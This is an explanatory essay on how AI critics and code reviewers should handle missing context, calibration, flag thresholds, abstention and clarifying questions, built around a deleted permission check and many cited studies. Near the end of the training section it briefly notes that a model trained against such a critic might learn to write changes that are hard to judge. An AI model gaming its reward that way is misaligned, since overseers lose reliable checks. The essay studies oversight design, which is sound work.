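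Kumar thinks the extra material drew the models' attention away from the changed lines. It may also have left less room for them. The prompts were only 2,000 to 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and the diff was meant to take up only about 40% of that space once the other material was included. The models also couldn't look anything up. The study is a reason to avoid fixed bundles of extracts, but it isn't evidence against a reviewer that can search a repository, such as OpenAI's.

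Automatic searches for similar code don't seem to help much either. In *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave five models the three extracts that best matched a code change in a keyword search. They report that this reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's precision from 8.7% to 5.8%.

That drop appears to be a labelling mistake. The paper reports recall by type of problem, and combining those figures gives Claude a recall of 43.6% with keyword search, which the main results table lists under GPT-5.2. The same check suggests the table has all five models' keyword-search results under the wrong names. With the names corrected, Claude's precision is 8.8%, and no model's precision or recall changes by more than about 1.3 percentage points.

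This makes sense because similar code is often not what a reviewer needs. The gateway's settings may share few words with the invoice code.

Zhang and colleagues also let the models choose their own context by running them inside Claude Code, a coding agent. Claude's precision rose to 39.9%, but its recall fell from 42.9% to 10.1%. Claude went from about 1.7 comments per code fragment to one for every eleven fragments. The other four models gained at most about six points of precision and lost most of their recall. The comparison can't separate the effect of better context from the effect of the agent's tendency to comment rarely.

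In the same study, engineers judged that 754 of 1,505 valid comments needed only the changed lines, 518 needed the rest of the file, and 233 needed other files or the description of the change. Reading the whole file is therefore a sensible early step. But the benchmark covers only what a reviewer could learn from the repository and the change's description, so it doesn't measure how often the context a reviewer needs is in a phone call like Ruth and Owen's.

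A critic can search more efficiently by starting from its provisional verdict. In Ruth's case, that verdict is "if nothing else checks permissions, this exposes every invoice", so the critic should look first for other permission checks. If it's about to pass a change, it should look for anything that would make the change unsafe, such as a group of customers whose requests bypass the gateway.

The most successful method in Luo and colleagues' study worked in a similar way. The reviewer turned the agent's log into questions, each with a place in the code to inspect, a possible counterexample and a specific test. A typical review cost $1.13 to $2.06 and took three to seven minutes. Reviews without the log cost $0.36 to $0.56 and took about two minutes. Reviews with only the written messages cost $0.45 to $0.60.

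The expensive method helped most with serious faults. It found 40.4% of the problems that had made the code fail its tests, compared with 22.9% without the log, though there were only 51 such problems. Two dollars is a small price for checking who can read a company's invoices, but it may be too much for reviewing a spelling correction.

Giving a critic more context also reduces privacy. To recognise the Tennessee girl's remark as a joke, the school's software would have needed her friends' conversation from that morning. Making school monitoring fairer this way would mean analysing more of what children say to each other. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella raise the same concern about health profiles, and suggest that these could stay on the user's device, expire or remain under the user's control. For code, Luo and colleagues recommend keeping existing access restrictions and removing passwords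 and other secrets from an agent's log before a reviewer reads it.

### Facts the critic can check

Suppose Ruth adds a note to her change saying that the gateway already checks permissions. The note helps, but it comes from the person whose work the critic is judging. Ruth could be mistaken, and an author who wanted to hide a fault could write the same sentence.

The critic can use the note to decide where to look. If it can read the gateway's settings, it can see what the gateway should do, including whether there is a rule for invoices. If it can run the system, it can test what the gateway actually does by trying to open another customer's invoice without permission. The result applies only to that particular request, so a successful test in America wouldn't reveal that European requests bypass the gateway.

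An example from Luo and colleagues shows how a reviewer can use a claim without accepting it. A coding agent was adding a feature to cattrs, a Python library that converts data from one form to another. Developers can write their own conversion rules for the library, and the agent wrote in its log that the new feature would still follow those rules.

The reviewer tested this by creating a rule that always produced 999. When it ran the new feature, the result was 1, so the feature had not used the rule. A reviewer that accepted the agent's claim without checking would have missed the bug, and one that never saw the claim might not have thought to test it.

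Some facts can't be confirmed by running the code. For example, a developer might say that the team wants no error handling in an early prototype. The team's own account may be the best evidence available, and the critic can report it as something the developer said. Hanna can then decide whether to accept it. Shah and colleagues' results suggest that labels like "unverified" also affect how a model uses information, though such labels may lead it to disregard a mostly correct record.

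### What to leave out

Some context is irrelevant to whether the work is sound but may still influence a critic's verdict. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) showed judges answers along with random scores presented as earlier evaluators' ratings. Seven of the eight judges gave lower marks when they saw these scores, and the effect ranged from very small to fairly large. In one test with GPT-4.1, adding a warning brought the estimated effect on accuracy to zero, although the true effect could have been about five percentage points in either direction. Leaving out the earlier scores avoids the problem more directly.

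An author's explanation of why the work is good may also make a critic less independent. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of code and writing, each with five planted errors. The model did some reviews in the same session that had produced the work, with the full conversation available, and others in a new session that contained only the finished work.

A new session that saw only the finished work had an F1 of 28.6%. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could be due to chance, and a second review in that session did clearly worse, at 21.7%. A new session that also saw the original request scored 23.8%, just short of a statistically significant difference from the one that saw only the finished work. Song left out one run of the original-session reviews because its records could not be verified. Including it would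 have made the new session look clearly better in every comparison. The experiment is therefore modest evidence for withholding how the work was produced.

This may be compatible with Luo and colleagues' finding that an agent's log helps. Their reviewer started in a separate session and could treat the log as someone else's evidence, whereas in Song's same-session reviews, the model was continuing the conversation in which it had written the work. Song cites research in which models could correct errors presented as someone else's but failed to correct 64.5% of the same errors in their own output.

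It may also help to hide the author's name from the critic. Song describes experiments in which several models debated a question, and removing the labels showing who gave each answer greatly reduced identity bias. A review is different from a debate, but a critic might also go easier on code from a senior engineer, even though the author's name doesn't affect whether a change like Ruth's deletion is safe. For similar reasons, Trębacz says that OpenAI's training for its reviewer should not depend on whether a person or an AI agent wrote the code.

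Withholding too much would recreate the original problem. Ruth's note contains both a justification and the fact that there is a gateway. The critic could first examine the change without the note and record any provisional flags, then check the note for facts that might overturn them. Luo and colleagues tested a version of this where the reviewer inspected the code before reading the log. This reviewer found more problems than one without the log, but slightly fewer than one that had the agent's written messages from the start. Because the study didn't measure precision, it can't show whether looking at the code first made the reviewer harder to mislead.

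Which details to remove depends on what the critic is judging. A code reviewer doesn't need the user's medical history, but a critic judging fitness advice may need to know that the user had an operation last month, though not the user's name.

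## How sure a critic should be, and when it should stay silent

Even if a company chooses carefully what context to supply, its critic will sometimes have to judge a change like Ruth's from the diff alone. The critic can still be useful if its confidence reflects what it can't see. A critic is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated critic gives each of 100 changes a 32% chance of being faulty, about 32 of them will be.

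### Averaging over the possible contexts

When some of the context is hidden, the right confidence is an average over the contexts that might be true:

P(fault | seen) = Σ P(fault | seen, c) × P(c | seen)

Here c is one possible context, and the sum runs over all of them. P(c | seen) is the chance that c is the true context, given what the critic can see. P(fault | seen, c) is the chance that the change is faulty, given what the critic can see and that c is the true context. The contexts must not overlap and must together cover every possibility.

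Suppose there is a 70% chance that another service checks permissions. If one does, Ruth's deletion has a 5% chance of being faulty, since the other check might miss some customers. If none does, the chance is 95%.

0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.32

A critic that reports 95% has assumed the context away. Its figure would be right if it knew that nothing else checks permissions.

The critic needs a basis for the 70%, such as a record of what happened after earlier deletions of permission checks. The figure should also reflect the title "clean up", which a programmer is more likely to use when the code is redundant. Context the critic hasn't thought of is harder to account for. The critic can include "something I can't see makes this safe" among the possibilities, though it will have to estimate the probability roughly.

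A critic that can see the gateway's settings would report 5% for some of these changes and 95% for others. It would be far more useful than the critic that reports 32% for all of them, but both could be perfectly calibrated, in which case their average confidence over many changes would be the same. A company can therefore test its critic by running it on a large batch of changes with and without the relevant context and comparing its average confidence. If the two averages are far apart, the critic is miscalibrated in at least one condition.

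The critic should also report the figures behind the 32%. If Hanna attended the gateway meeting, she may be 99% sure that another service does the check. She can then replace the critic's 70% with her own 99% and get a fault probability of about 6%, which she couldn't do with only the 32%.

### When a flag is worth raising

Is a 32% chance of a fault enough to bother Hanna? Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for the expected benefit of a flag:

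P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

The costs are what a correct flag saves, what it takes a person to check the flag, and the further damage a false alarm does. Writing these as S, V and A, and the probability that the flag is correct as p, a flag is worth raising when:

pS − V − (1 − p)A > 0

p > (V + A) / (S + A)

Suppose a correct flag saves 60 minutes, checking a flag takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The threshold is then 15/70, or 21%, so the critic should flag Ruth's change. If a false alarm wastes another 200 minutes because it holds up a release, the threshold rises to 205/260, or 79%, and the critic should stay silent.

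With the less harmful false alarm, the critic should flag the deletion unless it is at least 82% sure that another service checks permissions. With the more harmful one, it should flag the deletion only if the chance that another service checks permissions is below 18%. So two companies could reasonably want opposite behaviour from the same critic on the same diff.

If checking a flag takes more time than it could save, the confidence threshold is above 100% and the critic should never raise the flag. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook. They let developers adjust their reviewer with written instructions, from reporting only the most certain and critical problems to sharing as many findings as possible.

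### What a look-up is worth

The critic may also be able to search for the gateway before it decides. With the cheaper false alarm, flagging immediately has an expected benefit of:

0.32 × 60 − 5 − 0.68 × 10 = 7.4 minutes

Now suppose a free search always shows whether another service does the check. In the 70% of cases where one does, a flag would waste more time than it saved, so the critic stays silent and gains nothing. In the other 30%, it flags with 95% confidence, for a benefit of 51.5 minutes. The average benefit is 0.3 × 51.5, or 15.45 minutes, so the search is worth about 8 minutes. If the computing and delay it requires amount to less than that, the critic should search first.

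The search is even more useful when false alarms waste a lot of time. If each false alarm wasted 200 minutes, the critic would stay silent without the search and gain nothing. With the search, the average benefit is 12.6 minutes. A search has no value only when no result could change what the critic does.

Real searches miss things, and if this one fails to find an existing gateway one time in five, its value drops to about 6.4 minutes. An unsuccessful search should then raise the critic's confidence in a fault from 32% to 66%. A critic that jumps to 95% has wrongly assumed that the search would have found any gateway that existed.

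Models don't reliably look up answers, even when doing so is free. *Nudgeability* (2026) offered models a free tool guaranteed to give the correct answer, and they still answered directly on 19–96% of problems, depending mainly on the type of question. In most of the experiments they used the tool more on problems they would otherwise have got wrong, but typically by only 5.6 percentage points. A developer may therefore need to require a search when the critic's confidence falls in a certain range.

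More computing time can also help. Trębacz and colleagues found that it mostly improved their reviewer's calibration and reduced its false alarms. Even with little computing time, the reviewer found a large share of the known serious problems.

### People who don't know what they are missing

The formula requires a critic to notice that it lacks something. People are bad at this, even when the gap is obvious.

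In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, Lau, Geipel and colleagues (2022) had native Mandarin speakers say twelve ambiguous phrases in Mandarin. One of them, "What have you been up to?", could be a friendly question or a hint that the other person had been unfaithful. Each time, the speaker tried to convey one of four listed meanings by voice alone. A Mandarin-speaking listener, sitting back to back with the speaker, chose a meaning and judged whether the choice was right. Americans who knew no Chinese did the same from recordings, with the phrases and meanings translated into English.

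Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026) used a similar task in *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* to test whether people judge their understanding more accurately when they know part of a language. The table combines the results of both studies. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Listeners' native language | Language they heard | Actually right | Thought they were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | Mandarin | 44% | 85% |
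| English | Mandarin | 35% | 65% |
| Spanish | Spanish | 42% | 89% |
| Italian | Spanish | 40% | 80% |
| Italian | Northern Jiangsu Chinese | 26% | 54% |
| Mandarin | Northern Jiangsu Chinese | 30% | 83% |
| Mandarin | Spanish | 32% | 77% |

The phrases were deliberately ambiguous, so low accuracy was to be expected, but the listeners made surprisingly little allowance for it. Their confidence was also a poor guide to which answers were right. In the study by Lau and colleagues, the average correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.17 for Mandarin listeners and 0.15 for Americans, where 1 would be a perfect match.

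Partial understanding made the overconfidence worse. Italians overestimated themselves by 40 points with Spanish, which is close to Italian, and by 28 points with the Chinese dialect. Mandarin speakers wrongly thought they were better at the related Chinese dialect than at Spanish.

*Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* similarly reports that a small amount of medical knowledge made people considerably more confident and affected whether they looked for more information. If AI critics behave the same way, giving one a few of a team's documents could raise its confidence more than its accuracy.

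People can make this mistake without any language barrier. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) gave some of their 1,261 participants all the relevant information about a hypothetical situation and gave others about half of it. Those with half assumed they had enough to judge.

Authors are overconfident too. The Mandarin speakers thought their Mandarin-speaking listeners had understood them 70% of the time, but the actual figure was 44%. An outsider who has been told what the author meant may judge clarity better than the author does. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), overhearers who knew the speaker's intended meaning did not systematically overestimate how well the speaker had conveyed it. A critic that knows about the gateway might therefore be good at telling Ruth whether her description would make sense to a new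 colleague.

### Does a model's confidence fall when information is missing?

A capable model's confidence can fall much less than its accuracy. In *Identity or Evidence?*, Brilli and Georgila (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to predict whether a drug programme that had completed Phase II, the middle stage of clinical trials, would advance further. They gave the model files of genetic evidence linking the drug's target to a disease, then changed what it could see.

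| What the model received | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The names and the evidence | 78% | 73% |
| The names only | 84% | 72% |
| The evidence with the names hidden | 53% | 64% |
| A false identity | 20% | 71% |

The model probably relied on what it remembered about the real programmes, since it did well without the evidence. Hiding the names cut its accuracy by 25 points, almost to the score it would get by always giving the more common answer, but its confidence fell by only 9 points. It was nearly as confident with a false identity as with the true one. Across ten conditions, accuracy varied by 63 points and average confidence by 12.

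Some models remain fairly confident without evidence. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) tested a model that chooses from a fixed set of answers, using documents with the evidence removed. Its average confidence was 57%. Two further-trained versions averaged 67% and 83%, close to their confidence on documents that did contain evidence. On a question with three possible answers, the original model gave the same answer for 90.7% of the evidence-free documents, and one of the further-trained versions gave the same answer for all of them. The same kind of default assumption leads a critic to treat Ruth's gateway as nonexistent.

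There is some evidence that models do become less confident when they lack useful information. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) wrote 45 short cases in which a patient might have Alzheimer's disease or depression, and gave each to gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, in three formats. The model's confidence fell when a case left out useful details such as cognitive test results. In moderately clear Alzheimer's cases, it fell from 85% to 69%, while accuracy fell from 100% to 78%. But when similar cases contained conflicting evidence, the model was right only 44% of the time, and its confidence still averaged 73%.

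This was a small pilot, with only nine trials behind each of those figures. Its gaps may also have been unusually easy to notice, because a report on a patient with memory problems normally includes cognitive tests, whereas nothing in a diff shows that the gateway is missing.

### Choosing an answer when none is right

Abstention means giving no verdict because the evidence does not support one. Demir tested abstention in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) using excerpts from American court opinions. Each excerpt cited an earlier case, and a model had to choose from five options what that case had decided, or answer that none applied. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir had replaced the correct option with a similar one from another case, so "none" was the right answer.

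The table gives results for three language models and two decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of text.

| Model | Chose an option when none was right | Answered "none" when an option was right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| Perplexity's Decider | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Jev | 30.1% | 26.2% |

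In a pilot with 1,000 items, Demir also asked GPT-6 Luna for its confidence. It chose an option in 60% of the items that had no correct one, and its average confidence in those choices was 91%. Its expected calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models. To calculate this error, a researcher groups answers by stated confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group:

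calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. If a critic reported a 95% chance of a fault for each of 100 changes like Ruth's, and 32 were faulty, its error would be 0.63.

GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence was too high, but it partly separated good answers from bad ones. When Demir accepted only answers with a stated confidence of at least 90%, wrong choices fell to about the same level as when Demir used a decision model to veto doubtful answers. A company would need cases with known answers to find a threshold like this for its own critic.

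A model can abstain often and still abstain on the wrong items. Jev was the most cautious model in the table, but it also made more mistakes on items that had a correct option. By my calculation from Demir's results, Jev needlessly answered "none" about 800 more times than Gemini, yet it chose a wrong option almost as often, about 960 times in total compared with about 995 for Gemini.

These were mostly cheap models running with little or no reasoning, so stronger models may well do better. The test also removed the right option rather than the facts needed to recognise it, so it better represents a critic whose possible explanations don't include a gateway than one that suspects a gateway but can't check.

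In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answers to 500 medical questions with "insufficient information". The models differed widely in how often they chose that option, and some kept giving wrong answers with high confidence.

Another part of the study left the questions unchanged but added warnings that details might be missing. The warnings barely affected accuracy, which isn't necessarily a failure, since the questions still contained all their original information. GPT-5 did well, with accuracy of 82–84% and slightly lower confidence.

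Earlier results suggest that more reasoning doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that they should not have answered definitively. One question was how much medicine to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. Two models trained for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without that training.

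The reasoning models, all of them now old, often invented the missing details. They also expressed uncertainty while reasoning but then gave a definite answer. In the same way, a critic of Ruth's change could consider that there might be a gateway and then leave that possibility out of its flag. Instructions that described when to abstain helped somewhat.

One likely cause is the way developers score models. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer costs nothing, guessing is always at least as good as abstaining. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs k points and abstaining earns zero. A model then does best by answering only when:

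p > k / (1 + k)

If a critic gains one point for a right answer, loses four for a wrong one and scores zero for abstaining, it should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. A company that trains or selects a critic on accuracy alone gives it no reason to abstain.

### A judge that searches before it abstains

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, combine a confidence threshold, a search and abstention, with a statistical limit on errors. Their judge decides whether answers to factual questions are correct. The method works as follows:

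1. Collect cases for which the right verdict is known. These are the calibration cases.
2. Have the judge assess each case twice, once from its own knowledge and once with the top three web search results.
3. Record how uncertain it is each time. The score is highest when the judge gives "true" and "false" equal probability, and zero when it is certain.
4. Choose the highest acceptable error rate, such as 20%.
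5. Try many pairs of uncertainty thresholds, one for verdicts without search results and one for verdicts with them. For each pair, count the verdicts the judge would give and how many would be wrong.
6. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate for each pair. Among the pairs whose bound is within the limit, keep the one that lets the judge give the most verdicts.

In use, the judge gives its verdict immediately if its uncertainty is below the first threshold. Otherwise it searches and assesses the answer again. If its uncertainty is still above the second threshold, it abstains.

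To allow for luck, the upper bound is the highest true error rate at which a result this good would still occur at least 5% of the time. If 12 of 100 verdicts are wrong, the bound is about 19%, and if 120 of 1,000 are wrong, it is about 14%. Even with no errors, a company needs 59 verdicts to support a limit of 5%. A small team may take a long time to collect that many deleted permission checks.

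The measured error rate stayed within the limit in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and question set. Searching also let the judge give many more verdicts. On one question set, with a 20% error limit, a judge built on the small model Qwen3-8B gave verdicts on 7% of cases without searching and 82% with searching.

The search results may explain only part of the improvement. On another set of cases, the same judge gave verdicts on 5% without searching, 7% when asked to reconsider without new evidence, and 74% with search results. But it gave verdicts on 57% when given the search prompt with no results in it, so much of the increase on that set seems to have come from the different prompt.

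The way the method chooses its thresholds also weakens the guarantee. The upper bound is valid for one pair of thresholds chosen in advance, but the method tries many pairs and keeps the best, which may have done well partly by luck. Badshah and colleagues tested a strict correction for this, which reduced the 82% to 5% and the 74% to 30%. They consider it much too cautious and don't use it in their main results.

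The error rate counts wrong passes and wrong flags together. In a codebase where 2% of changes are faulty, a critic that passed everything would be wrong 2% of the time, so it would meet a 5% limit without catching any faults. A company that uses this method for code review should therefore set separate limits for flags and passes.

### When a new team arrives

The guarantee depends on the calibration cases resembling the later ones. Badshah and colleagues say that changing the task, judge or answering model requires new calibration, and readers can estimate from their tables what happens without it.

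The Qwen3-8B judge assessed answers to PopQA questions from another copy of the same model. With a 15% limit on wrong verdicts, the calibrated thresholds let it give a verdict on every answer, and 12% of the verdicts were wrong. The judge was right about only 77% of answers from a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, even with search results. If the old thresholds let the judge give verdicts on nearly all of those answers, about 23% of the verdicts would be wrong. With thresholds calibrated on Llama's answers, the judge gave verdicts on only 11% of them at the same limit.

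The questions and the judge were the same in both cases, and only the source of the answers had changed. A critic calibrated on one team's code could fail in the same way on another's.

Suppose 70 of 100 deleted permission checks come from teams behind a gateway and 30 from teams without one. A critic that reports a 32% chance of a fault for every deletion is calibrated overall, although the true rate is 5% for the first group and 95% for the second. If the company then buys a firm that has no gateway, nearly all of the new team's deletions will be faulty. The critic will still report 32%, because the new team's diffs look the same as the others.

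Some changes do less damage. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches about three months later, they got substantially different pages, but the old thresholds still kept errors within the limit, probably because the new pages were about as useful as the old ones. A company can't assume the same about a new team's unwritten arrangements, so before relying on the old thresholds, it should check a sample of the critic's verdicts on that team's work, including work the critic passed.

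### Faults that pass in silence

One objection to abstention is that it lets faults through. If the critic stays silent on 100 changes like Ruth's and nobody else examines them, 32 faulty changes go into the product. Badshah and colleagues assign abstentions to human review but did not include that review in their experiments, so their error limit does not show how many mistakes people would catch.

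Part of the answer is to count all the harm a missed fault could do. Sixty minutes may be a reasonable estimate for an ordinary bug, but exposing every customer's invoices could do far more harm. If catching the fault saves the equivalent of 6,000 minutes, the threshold for flagging it is only 3.3%, even when a false alarm wastes 200 minutes. The critic should then flag the change when it sees a 32% chance of a fault, and still flag it when finding the gateway lowers that chance to 5%. This is a reasonable argument for keeping two permission checks.

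The same argument could justify almost any flag, because someone can usually imagine a disaster. The critic should instead estimate the average harm prevented by flagging faults of that kind, including faults that another check would catch or that nobody would exploit.

A critic can also abstain openly. It could tell Hanna, "I couldn't determine whether another service checks permissions," without claiming that the code is faulty. She would have to spend some time reading this, but she may know the answer immediately. Silence could mean that the critic found the change safe, wasn't confident enough to object, or never considered permissions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. Their reviewer left no comment on 64% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent.

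Open abstentions need a threshold too, because a critic could attach several to every change. They are most useful when the possible fault is serious and one identifiable fact would settle the question.

In Demir's results, Gemini alone chose a wrong option in 18.4% of items and needlessly sent 3.0% to a person. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if Perplexity's Decider agreed, wrong choices fell to 9.4%, but needless reviews rose to 12.7%. By these figures, requiring agreement is worthwhile if a wrong choice is more than about 1.1 times as bad as a needless review. Like majority voting, requiring agreement would help much less with Ruth's diff.

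### Advising, blocking and training

The right threshold depends on what happens after a flag. If the critic only advises Hanna, she can dismiss a false alarm after a short check, so a threshold near 21% may be reasonable. If a flag automatically stops the release, the 79% threshold is more appropriate, unless the possible damage is very large. One critic can use both thresholds, so at 32% it would comment on Ruth's change without blocking it.

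Similarly, a 32% chance that a pupil's message is a real threat could justify a counsellor's question but not an arrest.

When a critic helps train another model, nobody has to check each flag, so V can be set to zero. In the first example, this lowers the threshold from 21% to 14%, which fits the looser standard that Trębacz and colleagues accept for training. But that calculation treats the harm from each false alarm as separate. Errors from a missing fact all push the model in the same direction, so each false alarm does more harm than the calculation assumes, and the right threshold is higher than 14%.

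A developer could leave out training examples that the critic can't judge. This avoids training the model on guesses, but the model also learns nothing about changes that depend on hidden context. If leaving an example out lowers the model's reward less than a flag would, the model might even learn to write changes that are hard to judge. Building the missing fact into the training task is usually better, since the developer can decide whether there is a gateway and tell the critic.

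## Letting the critic ask and the judged party answer

A critic that can ask Ruth questions can get the detail it needs, as the matchers in the tangram games could, instead of being just an overhearer. That includes facts that no document contains because she and Owen settled them on a call.

Before it gives a verdict, the critic could ask Ruth whether anything else checks permissions. It could instead raise the flag straight away and state the assumption behind it. It could also show Ruth the flag before Hanna sees it, let Ruth reply, and then judge the change again with her reply in its input.

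### A flag that states its assumption

The critic's original report was a flat accusation:

> This change lets any customer read any other customer's invoices.

A conditional flag would look more like this:

> This change removes a permission check. If nothing else checks permissions before a request reaches this code, any customer will be able to read any other customer's invoices. I can see only the changed lines. Does another service check permissions for every customer?

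Ruth can answer the second version in one sentence. The words "every customer" might also prompt Hanna to mention the European delay, or make Ruth realise that she doesn't know the answer.

A critic could attach several conditional flags to every change, just as it could with open abstentions, so it should keep to conditions that a particular person can settle. Trębacz and colleagues say that a deployed reviewer must avoid "over-asserting intent", because real code often comes with incomplete specifications. A conditional flag similarly avoids over-asserting facts about the system.

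Whether to ask first or flag first depends partly on who is available. Ruth has to answer the question, so asking takes her time as well as the computer's. If she is at her desk, a quick question may spare Hanna a false alarm. If Ruth has gone home and the release is tonight, Hanna needs the conditional flag now.

### Do models ask when they should?

Most of the evidence comes from assistants that answer requests rather than from critics. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues studied logs of people using ChatGPT and Bing Chat. The assistants asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their turns, compared with 6% for the users.

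The 2% figure alone doesn't show that the AI assistants clarified too little, because people playing the assistant in a comparison set clarified at about the same rate. But those people's users had to correct a misunderstanding in only 3% of turns, compared with 18% for the AI assistants' users. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed. Misunderstandings also came in runs. In the ChatGPT logs, the chance that a turn dealt with one rose from 12% to 30% when the previous such turn had also dealt with one.

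Models can often recognise ambiguities that they don't ask about. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. One was "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised well over half of the ambiguous ones. When asked only for an answer, even the models that requested clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

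Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask even less. If critics behave the same way, giving a critic some of a team's documents could discourage it from asking about the rest. Telling it to look for ambiguity has a drawback, since many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous.

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people seldom asked when wording was ambiguous, and that speakers often seemed to have left it ambiguous to save effort. Models built for reasoning asked more often than other models. When people did ask, they tended to act first and then check whether they were right. A conditional flag is similar, because the critic makes a provisional judgement and then checks it.

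Newer models sometimes ask unnecessary questions and sometimes ask too little. *LHAW* (2026) examined the questions AI agents asked during long tasks with missing instructions. Among trials where the agent asked something, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38%, and Gemini models asked too little in 31%. Across all the models, agents asked too little in 26% of these trials, and in 48% of those where they failed the task. The most common fault was packing several questions into one.

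Can better instructions fix this? Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone made models either ask every time or ask vague questions that didn't recover the missing information. They trained a model to ask better questions by measuring how much each reply helped:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

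A separate model that stays fixed during training supplies both probabilities. Suppose Ruth's change is sound, and her reply about the gateway raises the probability of the correct verdict from 68% to 95%. The gain is log(0.95/0.68), or about 0.33 with natural logarithms. If the critic asks "Anything else I should know?" and she says no, the probability stays at 68% and the gain is zero. A second reward, based on whether the original request was ambiguous, teaches the model when to ask. A developer would need cases with known verdicts to train a critic this way.

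*Asking What Matters* (2026) tested agents on software tasks with incomplete instructions, with a simulated user answering their questions. As the agents asked more, their performance often levelled off or fell, while the burden on the user grew. A critic can write fifty questions in seconds, but answering them would take Ruth an afternoon, so a limit of one or two questions per change seems sensible.

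### Questions can make people less careful

Answering questions can also change how closely people check what comes next. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to use an AI assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or arranging the installation of a smart lock. Each task had three firm requirements. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, and the assistant tailored its recommendations to their answers. Everyone received three recommendations, two of which broke one of the requirements.

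| | Answered no questions | Answered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a sound recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, since the recommendations suited these people better, but that doesn't explain all of it. Participants who had answered questions accepted 60% of flawed recommendations when the error was in a part of the plan that the questions had covered, and 43% when it was elsewhere. They pointed out the error 23% of the time when it was in a covered part and 37% when it wasn't. The questions about those parts were about the participants' preferences, not the requirement that the assistant broke.

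Their ratings of trust in the assistant did not differ significantly from the other group's, so a company might not detect this effect by surveying its users. If the same thing happens in code review, Hanna may look less closely at permissions after seeing that the critic asked Ruth about them. The critic's report should therefore state exactly what Ruth's answer settled. "Ruth says the gateway checks invoice requests; I have not tested this for European customers" is less likely to give Hanna false reassurance than "resolved with author".

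### What replies change

Academic peer review has long given authors a right of reply. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, authors can answer their reviewers before the final decision. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports that in 2024 and 2025, 75–81% of review scores stayed the same after the authors replied, 17–23% rose and about 1% fell. The most common change was from 5 to 6, which moved a paper from borderline to acceptable.

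The imbalance is unsurprising, since authors try to remove objections and have little reason to volunteer new faults. A right of reply should therefore help with false alarms like the one against Ruth, but will do little about faults the critic missed.

*Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) found that replies with evidence tended to go with higher scores, while vague or evasive replies tended to go with unchanged scores. This is encouraging, though better papers probably have better evidence behind them. Replies that simply agreed or disagreed could also go with higher scores, so evidence was apparently not all that mattered.

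### A judge who can't read the text

Ruth, who replies to the critic, has more information than it does and a stake in the verdict. Researchers have studied this problem through debate, in which two AI models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. In the version most relevant here, the debaters can read a text that the judge can't.

The best-known experiment of this kind is now mainly of historical interest. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used difficult questions about science-fiction stories, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong one. The two debaters had the whole story, typically about 7,000 tokens long. They argued for three rounds within a total limit of 900 words, and the judge saw only the question, the two answers and the debate. In a comparison condition called consultancy,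 a single adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, and took questions.

| Judge | No help | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the story got 92.5% right, so the debate made up for most of the accuracy the judge lost when it couldn't read the text. AI judges became more accurate as the researchers made debaters more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer. When the researchers made a lone adviser more persuasive, the judges became less accurate.

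Letting human judges question the debaters did not make the judges more accurate, which surprised the researchers. Perhaps each debater was already raising the points a judge would have asked about. Ruth's critic has no opposing debater to raise those points, so the result doesn't show that its questions would be useless.

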